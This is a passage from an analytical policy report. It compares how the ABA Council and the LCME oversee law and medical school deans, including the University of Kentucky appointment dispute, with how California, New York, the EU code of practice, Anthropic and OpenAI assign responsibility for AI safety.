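Politics intensified the dispute. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, a Democrat, complained that the university had chosen the only finalist the law faculty hadn't recommended and had departed from its own requirements. "They had to come from academia, and this individual didn't meet any of it," he told reporters, according to the public radio station WEKU (2026). He suggested that the judge's Republican connections explained the choice. Beshear had himself appeared before Van Tatenhove in court. DiPaola denied any outside influence, and Van Tatenhove told the Kentucky Kernel, the student newspaper, that his previous jobs had required him to stay out of partisan politics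 and that he had done so. The only public evidence of political interference is the judge's connections, which don't show that anyone used them.

### Were the circumstances extraordinary?

When the University of Kentucky announced the appointment in March, it expected the trustees to vote on it. The university later amended the announcement to explain that the new dean was not seeking tenure and that the appointment didn't need the trustees' approval. ABA Journal's *University of Kentucky's board of trustees changes rules* reports that university leaders decided the appointment could go ahead without the board because it didn't include a tenured post.

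Not seeking tenure also let Van Tatenhove avoid a faculty review. For a senior hire with tenure, Kentucky's usual process includes three letters from outside evaluators, written judgments from professors of the same or higher rank, and a vote by a college committee. He might well have failed that review, given what the faculty thought of his record. But because he would not have tenure, the university had to rely on the "extraordinary circumstances" exception to Standard 203's tenure rule.

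DiPaola made the case for the exception to a committee of trustees on April 23. He gave five reasons:

- The law school faced rising costs, growing debt and dependence on the university's general funds.
- It needed new graduate, online and continuing education programs to match enrollment and the job market.
- AI was changing legal practice and what employers expected of lawyers.
- Students needed better routes into jobs, and the faculty needed support to develop.
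- The school had to raise more money from donors and alumni.

He concluded that the school needed someone with executive experience. The University of Kentucky's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Academic and Student Affairs Committee* (2026) paraphrase him as telling the trustees that the judge was "an extraordinary candidate for an extraordinary moment".

Nearly every law school could write this list. DiPaola described the financial strain as "nationwide" and AI as something "every law school must address". In the AALS survey five years earlier, 69% of deans named fundraising as one of their most important responsibilities and 61% named budgets. If such pressures justify appointing a dean without tenure, almost any university could do so at almost any time, and the tenure rule would no longer require anything.

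The university could fairly answer that a common problem can be extraordinary in degree. Many businesses lose money in a recession, but only some are about to fail. Kentucky's law school may have been in unusually bad shape, but DiPaola's public case rested on the kinds of pressure it faced. He offered no comparison showing that its debt or enrollment was worse than at other law schools.

A second defense draws on the same AALS survey. Fundraising and budgeting were the areas where most deans had felt underprepared, so it is reasonable to look outside academia for someone with those skills. Van Tatenhove had managed budgets and staff as US attorney. He had less recent practice at raising money because the ethics code for federal judges largely bars them from soliciting donations.

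Even a real emergency would not be enough by itself, because the exception concerns tenure and the university should be able to explain why its circumstances called for a dean without it. Kentucky had three other finalists who worked at law schools and whom the faculty found acceptable. DiPaola did not show that they were unable to manage a budget or raise money. His strongest argument would have been the two failed searches, which were specific to Kentucky and suggested that conventional methods weren't working, though the three acceptable finalists would have weakened that argument too. He listed the searches for the trustees, but not among the extraordinary circumstances.

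DiPaola also gave the same five reasons for both exceptions he needed, one to the tenure rule and one to the guidance on faculty objections. The two exceptions call for different explanations, because a school might have a good reason to hire an outsider but no good reason to choose the one outsider its faculty had rejected.

The public evidence supports the faculty's reading of Standard 203 better than the university's, but the university's reading is still possible because the Council has not defined the exception.

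### The trustees change the appointment policy

The full board met on April 24, and several trustees were unhappy. One of them, Clark Williams, pointed out that the university needed good cause to override a substantial majority of the faculty, but the board didn't know how much opposition there had been. The university's rules prevented him from bringing the appointment to a vote, according to the University of Kentucky's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Trustees* (2026). The trustees had made those rules in June 2024, when they voted 19 to 1 for changes that gave the president more authority.

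Another trustee, Jim Gray, complained that earlier communications had led the board to expect a vote on the dean. He moved that a group of university stakeholders revise the rules to let trustees vote on such appointments. The motion passed 19 to 1. The dissenter, Robert Vance, a graduate of the law school, said the existing search process was thorough and had produced a sound result. The law school's Visiting Committee, an outside advisory group, unanimously backed the president's choice, according to its chair, Charles English. He had interviewed all four finalists and thought Judge Van Tatenhove was the strongest. He also said he thought the appointment complied with the accreditation standards.

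The group that studied the rules was not especially independent. A sitting dean and an adviser to the president led it, and Blanton, the spokesperson who had defended the appointment, was a member. Its comparison of 40 universities was still useful. *Update from Governing Regulations Review Work Group* (Bush and Wright, 2026) found that 12 required their boards to approve deans. At 23, the president or other administrators could make the appointment, and at the other five the policy was unclear.

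The group also reviewed Kentucky's own record from July 2014 to June 2024, when the board approved all 25 permanent dean appointments that administrators sent it and held none back for further review. The group treated this as a sign that board approval added little. That may be right, but we would also expect a perfect record if administrators avoided sending names the board might reject. Van Tatenhove's case suggests that a vote can matter more when an appointment is controversial.

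Getting board approval takes time. The group found that senior hires with tenure waited an average of 244 days from when the provost's office received an approved offer letter to when the board considered the appointment. Most of the delay came from the university's internal steps before the board was involved.

The group offered the trustees three options: leave dean appointments with administrators, vote only on a dean's academic post, or resume approving deans as they had before 2024. The Kentucky Kernel's *UK votes to move dean appointment authority to Board of Trustees* reports that the board voted on June 30 to restore its approval of deans. The new rule needed a further reading at the September meeting. The president would still run each search and name the preferred candidate, and the change did not affect Van Tatenhove.

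This is the clearest institutional change to come out of the dispute, and the accreditor did not publicly order it. Standard 203 played a part, because Williams and Gray both cited it. But the governor's criticism and the trustees' annoyance at losing their vote also mattered, and the public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### Two courts and no ruling on Standard 203

In July 2026 a law professor, Ramsi Woodcock, sued in federal court to stop Van Tatenhove from taking office. Woodcock had reported the appointment to the university's president as possible misconduct within a week of the announcement. He was also in a separate dispute with the university, which had removed him from the classroom in July 2025 and investigated him over a speech about Israel and Palestine. That dispute made him an awkward representative for the faculty, though it does not make his argument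 about accreditation wrong.

ABA Journal's *Suspended Kentucky law professor seeks to block appointment of incoming dean* reports that his complaint cited the Council's rules on tenure and faculty objections. But his legal claim rested on the First Amendment. He argued that a dean who wasn't a tenured professor would undermine the faculty's shared message that their scholarship came from a peer-reviewed search for truth. He asked the court to bar Van Tatenhove from serving and to put the Faculty Executive Committee in the dean's place. The other judges in Van Tatenhove's district stepped aside, and Judge Benjamin Beaton of the neighboring district took the case.

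On July 20, the day the new dean was due to start, Beaton refused to issue a temporary restraining order. He said Woodcock hadn't shown that he could sue on behalf of the whole faculty, that the faculty had a collective message about its scholarship, or that a new dean would stop the faculty from expressing it. On July 31 he also refused to speed up the exchange of evidence or to hold an early hearing on a preliminary injunction, an order that would have applied while the case continued.

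In the July 31 order in *Woodcock v. Van Tatenhove* (2026), Judge Beaton of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky wrote that he had not yet decided the request for a preliminary injunction, although he thought it was unlikely to succeed. Some press coverage, including ABA Journal's *Federal judge clears way for Kentucky law dean to take office*, was therefore slightly wrong to describe the outcome as a refused injunction. Beaton also did not rule on whether the appointment complied with Standard 203.

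Woodcock withdrew the federal case in early August and filed a new one in state court, with a more promising argument. His lawyers say that his employment contract obliges the university to comply with accreditation requirements, and that appointing Van Tatenhove broke the contract (Horsley, 2026, *Professor's varied lawsuits against University of Kentucky*). If a court accepted this, a professor could enforce an accreditation rule without waiting for the accreditor. The court would also have to decide what "extraordinary circumstances" means, which the Council has avoided doing. The claim appears to be undecided.

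Van Tatenhove, now in the job, offered Woodcock a spring course to teach on December 1, according to ABA Journal's *Law school offers law prof spring class as investigative report comes out* (2026). He told the law school that the university's investigation had found no evidence of unprofessional conduct by Woodcock in the classroom. By then the university had spent more than $1 million on lawyers defending against five lawsuits from Woodcock, most of them unrelated to the deanship.

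The Council has not said whether it thinks Kentucky complied. In April a spokesperson for the American Bar Association said its accreditation body doesn't comment on particular schools, and no public finding against Kentucky has followed. The Council may be making inquiries in private, it may be leaving the question for the law school's next full review, or it may have accepted the university's explanation. During the same months, the federal government was deciding whether to keep recognizing the Council. That gave the Council a reason to avoid a fight over a dean with Republican connections, although nothing public shows that this influenced it. Without a ruling from the Council, any other university that wants a law dean without tenure can point to Kentucky as an example.

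## Where does an accreditor's power come from, and who oversees it?

An accreditor's power comes mainly from the state courts and boards that rely on its judgment when they license lawyers and doctors. Federal money and reputation add to it. The ABA Council and the LCME could probably keep most of their power without the federal government's approval, but losing it would badly hurt some schools and students. That gives the government leverage over both accreditors, which the Trump administration began to use in 2025.

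### Licenses, money and reputation

A state's highest court usually sets the rules for admission to the bar. When a court admits only graduates of ABA-accredited schools, it makes a private body's standards a condition of practicing law. New York has treated the ABA as its only accreditor of law schools since 1998, according to Salkin and Rosenblum. Because many states rely on the same accreditor, graduates can move between them, which helps students who don't yet know where they will work.

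The LCME has more power over its schools. Graduates of an American MD school can enter residency, the supervised hospital training that new doctors need before they can practice independently, only if the LCME has accredited the school. Its accreditation also gives them access to the licensing examination and to licenses in most states. Osteopathic and foreign graduates qualify by separate routes.

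Licensing rules often require only a degree from a program that a specific agency has accredited, though some also require the agency to have federal recognition (Blake, 2026, *How Will Trump’s New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*). Many states could therefore keep admitting graduates of ABA-accredited schools to the bar exam even if the Education Department stopped recognizing the Council.

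The federal government provides more than $100 billion a year in student grants and loans, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), its proposal for new rules on accreditors. Students can use this money only at a college that a recognized accreditor has approved. At 184 of the 197 ABA law schools, that approval comes from the accreditor of the whole university, and the same is normally true of medical schools. The other 13 law schools are freestanding and may need the Council's approval for their students to receive aid.

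Veterans' benefits depend on the Council much more. Blake (2026) reports in *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* that a law school qualifies for the GI Bill, which pays for veterans' education, only if a federally recognized legal accreditor approves it and its graduates are eligible for the bar exam in all 50 states. The Council is the only such accreditor, so if the Council lost recognition, every law school in the country would lose GI Bill eligibility.

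Reputation is the hardest of these to measure. When the Texas Supreme Court was considering whether to drop its ABA requirement, a group of Texas law deans argued for keeping it because accreditation assures students of a basic level of quality and lets graduates seek licenses in other states. We will learn more from whether Texas schools keep paying for accreditation that their state no longer requires. If they do, they presumably find it worth the cost.

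| Source of power | ABA Council | LCME | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to practice | Many states require it; Texas and Florida stopped in 2026 | Needed for the national exam and by most state boards | State courts in law; examiners and state boards in medicine |
| Residency | Does not apply | Needed by graduates of American MD schools | The bodies that oversee residencies |
| Federal student aid | Direct only for freestanding schools | Normally comes through the university's accreditor | Congress and the Education Department |
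| GI Bill | Every law school needs it | The law school rule does not apply | Congress and the Education Department |
| Reputation | Helps graduates move between states | Helps graduates move between states | Nobody directly |

### States that rely on the ABA less

The Texas Supreme Court gave final approval to its change on January 6, 2026, and Florida's followed on January 15. In December 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had written to the Texas court to complain that the ABA had a monopoly on accrediting law schools. Other states were still considering changes in May 2026. Ohio's supreme court had announced an advisory committee, Tennessee's had asked for public comments, and an Iowa House committee had advanced a bill to end the state's requirement.

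California has had a mixed system for years, with 18 law schools accredited by the ABA and 21 accredited only by the state bar's Committee of Bar Examiners. Salkin and Rosenblum report that 24% of test-takers from the state-accredited schools and 13% of those from unaccredited schools passed the July 2024 bar exam. The AALS cites results like these as a reason to keep a national accreditor. But schools outside the ABA system probably admit many students whom ABA schools turn away, so the figures don't show how much accreditation itself contributes.

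In Florida, the change followed a dispute over one school. In August 2025 the Council found that St. Thomas University College of Law had not complied with its rule on nondiscrimination. On November 6 the state's attorney general accused the ABA of discriminating against the school because of its Christian values, and on November 14 the Council announced that the school now complied. The timing makes it look as if the Council backed down, though the school may have submitted its evidence well before the attorney general's accusation. The Florida court still dropped the ABA requirement two months later.

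### How federal recognition works

An accreditor that wants recognition petitions the U.S. Department of Education, whose staff compare the accreditor's rules and practices with a long list of criteria in federal regulations. For the Council's current petition, department staff observed visits to two law schools, sat in on training for Council members and reviewed files. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity, a panel of outside advisers, then meets to make a recommendation, and a senior department official decides. The federal government first recognized the Council in 1952 and last renewed its recognition in 2021, for five years.

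One criterion requires an accreditor to be "separate and independent" from any related trade or professional association. The association can't choose the people who make accreditation decisions, collect the accreditor's dues along with its own, or review the accreditor's budget. The accreditor must have conflict-of-interest guidelines, and at least one-seventh of its decision-makers must represent the public. The criterion applies to the Council because freestanding law schools can use the Council's accreditation to qualify for student aid.

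One-seventh of a body with 21 voting members is three people. Legal educators can hold many of the other seats, so the criterion protects the Council more from the bar association than from the law schools.

### The dispute over the Council's recognition

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation that called the Council's diversity standard a blatant violation of the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The order also singled out the LCME, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Medical schools ditch DEI*. NTD's *National Medical School Accreditor Scrapping DEI Requirements* reports that the LCME dropped its diversity requirements too.

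The Council had suspended its diversity standard in February 2025, two months before that order but a month after an earlier one against diversity programs. It extended the suspension twice and repealed the standard in 2026, but these concessions didn't settle the dispute.

In August 2026 the department's staff recommended that it deny the Council recognition. Their summary lists 26 criteria that the Council failed to meet, and none of the problems it describes concerns diversity. For 19 of the criteria, the problem was at least partly that the Council had not supplied an updated edition of its standards and rules. A few problems were more substantial. For example, staff wanted to see the research behind the bar passage rate that the Council requires of law schools, and evidence that the Council had promptly told the government when it began action against a school.

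The administration's public complaint was quite different. Cirrone (2026) reports in *Trump administration takes steps to chip away at American Bar Association's power* that the administration accused the ABA of pushing diversity ideology on future lawyers. It's reasonable to suspect that the missing documents were a pretext. Still, the Council requires a great deal of paperwork from law schools, so it is in a weak position to object when the government asks for the same.

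The advisory committee deadlocked on September 23 when none of its members' rival proposals won a majority, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fed. Panel At Standstill Over ABA Law School Accreditor Role*. Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue* reports that the committee declined to take any position the next day. Experts said in Law360 Pulse's *Legal Ed Faces Uncertain Future Amid ABA Accreditor Fight* that politics seemed to have overshadowed substance at the hearing.

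Nicholas Kent, the department's chief higher education official, has until December 23, 2026, 90 days after the committee's meeting ended, to decide. He had not announced a decision when Blake's article on veterans appeared on December 3, and the department would not comment. Barmak Nassirian of Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group, told Blake that officials "don't quite realize" how removing one accreditor could backfire.

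If Kent denies recognition, the affected law schools would have 18 months to find another recognized accreditor, according to Wisevoter's *Education Department Weighs Rescinding ABA Accreditor Status* (2026), a summary of Blake's article. There is no other recognized law school accreditor, and it isn't settled whether the grace period would cover the GI Bill.

A new accreditor could form, and a federal rule that the department finished in October makes that easier. Until now, an accreditor had to operate for at least two years before seeking recognition. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that from July 1, 2027, it can instead show that it has standards, procedures and at least one application from a school. If the 18 months began in late December, a new accreditor would have about a year under the easier rule to win recognition and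 start approving law schools.

### The antitrust case and the ABA's reply

The better argument against the Council long predates this dispute. Besides its claim about faculty salaries, the Justice Department's 1995 antitrust suit alleged that the accreditation rules kept unaccredited schools from competing. The 1996 settlement was a consent decree, which a court could enforce. In June 2006, the department asked the court to hold the ABA in civil contempt, and the ABA admitted violating the decree.

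Because the case settled, no court decided whether the original allegations were true. The Massachusetts School of Law, which the ABA had refused to accredit, brought its own antitrust suit and lost in the trial court and on appeal. The 2006 admission shows that the ABA, even under a court's supervision, failed to follow rules meant to stop self-serving standards. It doesn't prove that accreditation had raised salaries, because it concerned the terms of the decree.

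In its letter to Texas, the FTC argued more broadly that the ABA makes every law school follow an "expensive, elitist model of legal education", and that students pay more as a result. Thies, then the Council's chair, denied that accreditation places undue burdens on schools. He pointed out that other professions also have a single national accreditor and that state authorities have the final say on who gets a license. He also warned that requiring approval from several accreditors would raise schools' fees and compliance costs.

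He is probably right about fees, but that doesn't address the FTC's main complaint. Accreditation fees are a small part of the cost of running a law school. Full-time professors and classroom teaching cost far more, and the Council has had rules on both.

The Council began to loosen those rules in November 2026, when it voted for changes that would also let schools admit more students without a bachelor's degree (Farrington, 2026, *ABA Council Loosens Law School Rules*). The changes should let some schools operate more cheaply. They also suggest that some of the old requirements were less essential than the Council had long maintained, although under this much political pressure the Council might have relaxed rules it still thought useful.

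### Separating accreditors from their sponsors

The Council has also tried to put more distance between itself and the bar association. It amended its bylaws to reduce how often the ABA's House of Delegates can review a change to the standards, and to state that the House only gives feedback before the Council decides. A second amendment created a distinct Accreditation Council within the legal education section. In December 2025 the Council announced a committee, including state supreme court justices, to review its standards.

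These steps did not satisfy the department's staff. They asked for the approved text of the new bylaws, which they said the Council had not provided. They also asked what role the wider association plays in electing Council members, because the vote takes place at the ABA's annual meeting. They reasoned that if the House's feedback shapes the Council's final decisions, the Council still has to explain how those decisions are independent. That seems a fair question, though asking for the House's feedback is very different from having to follow it.

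The new federal rule goes much further and will affect medicine as well as law. The department negotiated a draft with representatives of higher education in the spring of 2026 and published its proposal in August. The FTC (2026) endorsed the proposal as a way to promote competition among accreditors. Spitalniak reports that the department released the final version on October 29 with "no substantive changes". The rule takes effect on July 1, 2027.

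The old separation requirement covered accreditors whose approval gives access to student aid. The new one also covers programmatic accreditors, which approve particular degree programs rather than whole colleges, according to *AIM Rulemaking Reaches Consensus, Advancing Major Accreditation Changes* (2026) by AACOM, which represents osteopathic medical colleges. Programmatic accreditors that want recognition will no longer be able to rely on a professional association for money, staff, technology or office space.

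The proposal set specific rules for separating an accreditor from a related association. From July 2028, the two could not have offices in the same building, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Education Proposes Sweeping Changes to Accreditation Regulations*. The accreditor also could not seek feedback from the association, which would seem to rule out the House of Delegates' comments. People who write an accreditor's standards could not vote on whether schools meet them. The Council and the LCME do both jobs today, so each might need a second body.

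The rule raises a question about the LCME's two sponsors, which appoint its secretariat. One of them, the AAMC, counts all 160 LCME-accredited American medical schools among its members, so it has an interest in lenient reviews even if it takes no part in them. Individual reviewers can have conflicts too. Two leaders of New York University's medical school complained in an article that some LCME visitors and committee members also work as consultants for schools they assess, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *LCME defends med school accreditation process*. The LCME replied that the article contained many inaccuracies and that its process matched the Education Department's standards.

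Both sponsors, the American Medical Association and the AAMC, oppose the rule and are preparing for a legal fight, Brady (2026) reports in *AMA, AAMC up in arms over new accreditation rule*. One question is whether the department has the legal power to impose it. Another objection is practical: a small accreditor would have to replace staff and services that a large association now provides. Instead of resisting, the American Veterinary Medical Association and the Association of Theological Schools have both announced plans to split from their accreditors. Blake found broad agreement among policy experts that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, but less agreement that the rule will fix the problem.

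### Is an accreditor really separate from the ministry?

Accreditors are fairly independent of the government when they judge a particular school. There is no public evidence that an Education Department official decided the outcome of a law or medical school's review. The LCME's experience with nutrition suggests that accreditors are less independent when they write standards.

On August 27, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote to demand more nutrition teaching in medical education. They called for "binding assessment requirements", not "symbolic support". The LCME (2025) describes a polite reply on September 4 agreeing that nutrition was important and noting that medical schools already taught it.

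That same month, the LCME gave initial approval to a new element on nutrition. In its call for comments, the LCME (2025) explained that it added the element to address an "explicit requirement" for nutrition content. It had been rewriting that part of its standards since at least February, and it still took public comments for three months before a final vote. Doctors also have good reasons to learn about nutrition. But the letter probably influenced the timing.

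The new rule will make this kind of influence more routine. Accreditors will have to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and they can't enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. The August proposal would also require them to ensure that schools comply with all applicable federal and state laws. NPR's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) traces the rule to a 2023 campaign speech in which Trump promised to reclaim universities from the "radical left". A later administration could use the same power for different purposes.

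The department can reasonably answer that accreditors help decide where more than $100 billion of public money goes each year, so someone accountable to voters should check their work. The antitrust case shows what can happen when professionals oversee themselves. But this argument is much stronger for checking whether accreditors are honest and competent than for telling them which subjects or viewpoints to promote.

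An accreditor can also give up federal recognition. ASPA's *Federal Recognition Is a Choice* (2026), a statement from an association of professional accreditors, argues that its members don't need the government's approval to do their main work. This argument is more convincing for some accreditors than for others. The LCME could probably withdraw and keep its power over medical schools, as long as licensing authorities kept accepting its judgment. If the Council withdrew, veterans would lose their benefits at every law school, and students at freestanding law schools could lose federal loans.

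## Who answers for safety at a frontier AI developer today?

Neither California nor New York requires a frontier AI developer to name a person who answers for safety. New York's 2025 law, as enacted, included such a rule, but the state dropped it in March 2026. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, because it calls for a senior executive to monitor risk without also running research or products. Among the companies, Anthropic has described its safety post in the most detail. OpenAI has a head of safety but hasn't published her formal powers.

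### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

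SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects. One of them, "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", is the law's only rule on who should be in charge. A company could satisfy it with a safety officer, a committee, or a page explaining how several departments share the work.

Nobody has to sign the framework or certify that the company follows it, but California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its framework. The ban partly substitutes for a certificate, since a company that falsely claims to comply is breaking the law. However, the company is liable, not the executive who approved the statement, and a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

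Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53's whistleblower rules would do more for a safety officer, because they cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against such an employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or the employee's boss. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer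 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

That is more protection than either accreditor gives a dean, but it covers reporting information, and much of a safety officer's job is making judgments. An officer fired after telling the chief executive that a model was dangerous would have a good claim. The claim would be weaker if the officer was fired for repeatedly delaying models whose danger was uncertain, because the company could say it wanted someone with better judgment.

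Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The directors therefore get safety information that doesn't depend on the safety officer or the chief executive.

### The clause that New York dropped

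New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The 2025 text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required every large developer to write a safety protocol and, in it, to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

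The requirement was modest, since a developer could designate several people and the act had no rules on their qualifications, powers or dismissal. The public might not have learned their names, because a developer could redact its published protocol to protect employees' privacy, but the state could have asked for a fuller copy and found out who was responsible.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the legislature finished the amendments on March 11, 2026, and that she signed them on March 27. The original act was due to take effect 90 days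 after signing, around March 19, so the clause on senior personnel may have been in force for about a week.

The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one closely modeled on SB 53. The new article uses California's phrase about internal governance practices but has no clause on senior personnel. It also cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

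Hochul's published complaint was about the act as a whole, so New York probably dropped the clause because the law it was copying never had one.

The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does require a large developer to name a first, second and third point of contact in a disclosure statement, which it must file before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. These contacts receive questions from the government, a job a junior lawyer could do. DWT notes that the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

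New York could still bring back a named officer without a new law. The Department of Financial Services, which will run the program, has broad power to write rules, and the disclosure statement must include any information its new AI office requires. Requiring the name of a responsible executive would be a small addition. However, the Trump administration wants to override state AI laws and could challenge New York's before the department writes such a rule.

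ARI's blueprint, which would require a named officer, is not a bill.

### The EU's four jobs

The European Union divides responsibility for safety among several people. Its voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models.

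Commitment 8 in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out four responsibilities, and a company that assigns them as follows is presumed to comply with that part of the code:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** executives who run activities that create risk, such as the head of research, manage the risk from those activities.
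- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, conducts risk assessments and monitors how the company handles risk.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole system is adequate.

The executive in charge of monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may create systemic risk, such as research and product development. Ownership is therefore a line role, while monitoring and assurance are control roles. Anthropic's 2025 legislative proposal gave one officer both kinds of role. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

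The code also expects the company's leaders to make sure that each of these people has enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer could do very little without computing power, which is needed to test large models and which research teams also want. The LCME's rule on a dean's "sufficient resources" has a similar purpose.

The code's provisions on independence are weaker. It has no rule on who appoints or can dismiss the monitoring executive, or whom that person reports to. Companies are expected to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists some possible signs of one, such as giving safety staff enough independence and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. But these are examples, and a company could presumably have a healthy culture without all of them.

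A company that follows the code must also explain how it decided to proceed with a model, in a report that normally reaches the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. European officials may therefore know more than the public about who approves a release. They could learn less about decisions to stop, because a company might not file a report on a model it never releases.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. They include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the American penalties. But the Commission enforces the act, and companies may comply with it without following the code, so the Commission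 probably couldn't fine a company simply for having no chief risk officer.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In the first version of its safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the officer as a designated member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks that major contracts are consistent with it, and monitors whether the work has enough resources.

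The officer also helps decide whether to release models. Anthropic's experts write a risk report, collect comments on it from colleagues and usually from outsiders, and send it to the chief executive and the officer. Those two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy the model. This probably means that both must agree, which would let the officer block a release, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

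Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board's members, usually receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. But if a major reason for accepting a risky model is that competitors' models already create much the same danger, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company racing its competitors will find that reasoning tempting.

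The policy's governance section doesn't name the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was taking over the job from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee and probably has no trouble reaching the chief executive. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the research he is supposed to check. If Anthropic follows the EU code's model arrangement, it will need another executive for the monitoring role, because the person in that role can't also be responsible for research.

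The governance section also does not specify how Anthropic chooses the officer, whom the officer reports to, or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer can block a release only as long as the chief executive tolerates it.

The policy does more to protect staff from the officer. Employees can raise suspected violations with at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, which would make it harder for two executives to quietly approve a weak one. About once a year, it hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures.

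Anthropic can change all of this quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, and another followed in July. Some changes added checks. The April 29 version, for example, let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The board must approve each change in consultation with the trust, but no outside body has to. By comparison, the LCME gives medical schools more than a year's notice of new standards.

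### OpenAI's head of safety and its committees

OpenAI spreads responsibility more widely. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The advisers can't stop a release themselves, so they have less formal power than Anthropic's officer.

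The board committee has more power. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, and Altman was no longer a member. The committee looks like the strongest check at OpenAI because it doesn't depend on Altman's agreement. But like the board Caputo described, it depends on insiders for information, because the company's leaders brief it on the safety tests.

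OpenAI did not name the members of its Safety Advisory Group when it published the 2025 framework. A spokesperson said someone named Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, is even less specific about which people are responsible for managing risk. Its page on the subject assigns US compliance to one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and EU compliance to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The page names no individual and does not specify who fills the EU code's ownership, monitoring and assurance roles. For the EU, though, the document is only a public summary, so the full version may be more specific.

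Outsiders can't easily tell how much the directors of an Irish subsidiary could do about a model that the American company trains. They could presumably object to its release in Europe, but they would probably have less power to stop its training.

The people have changed as well. TNW reports that OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research division in July 2026 and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which Dylan Scandinaro had run for only about five months. OpenAI denied the report on August 18, saying that the researchers leading work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

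The team's work now seems to be divided by subject among senior staff, whether or not the team still exists. A reasonable argument for this is that a central safety team can end up writing reports that engineers ignore, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. But specialists inside a product team may feel pressure to help it ship. Having them all report to Jain should reduce that pressure, if she has enough authority.

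OpenAI has not published whom Jain reports to, how it chose her, or the terms on which it could dismiss her. Because safety is now part of research, she may well report to the executive in charge of research. That would make her less independent than the EU code's monitoring executive, even if she runs no research projects herself.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

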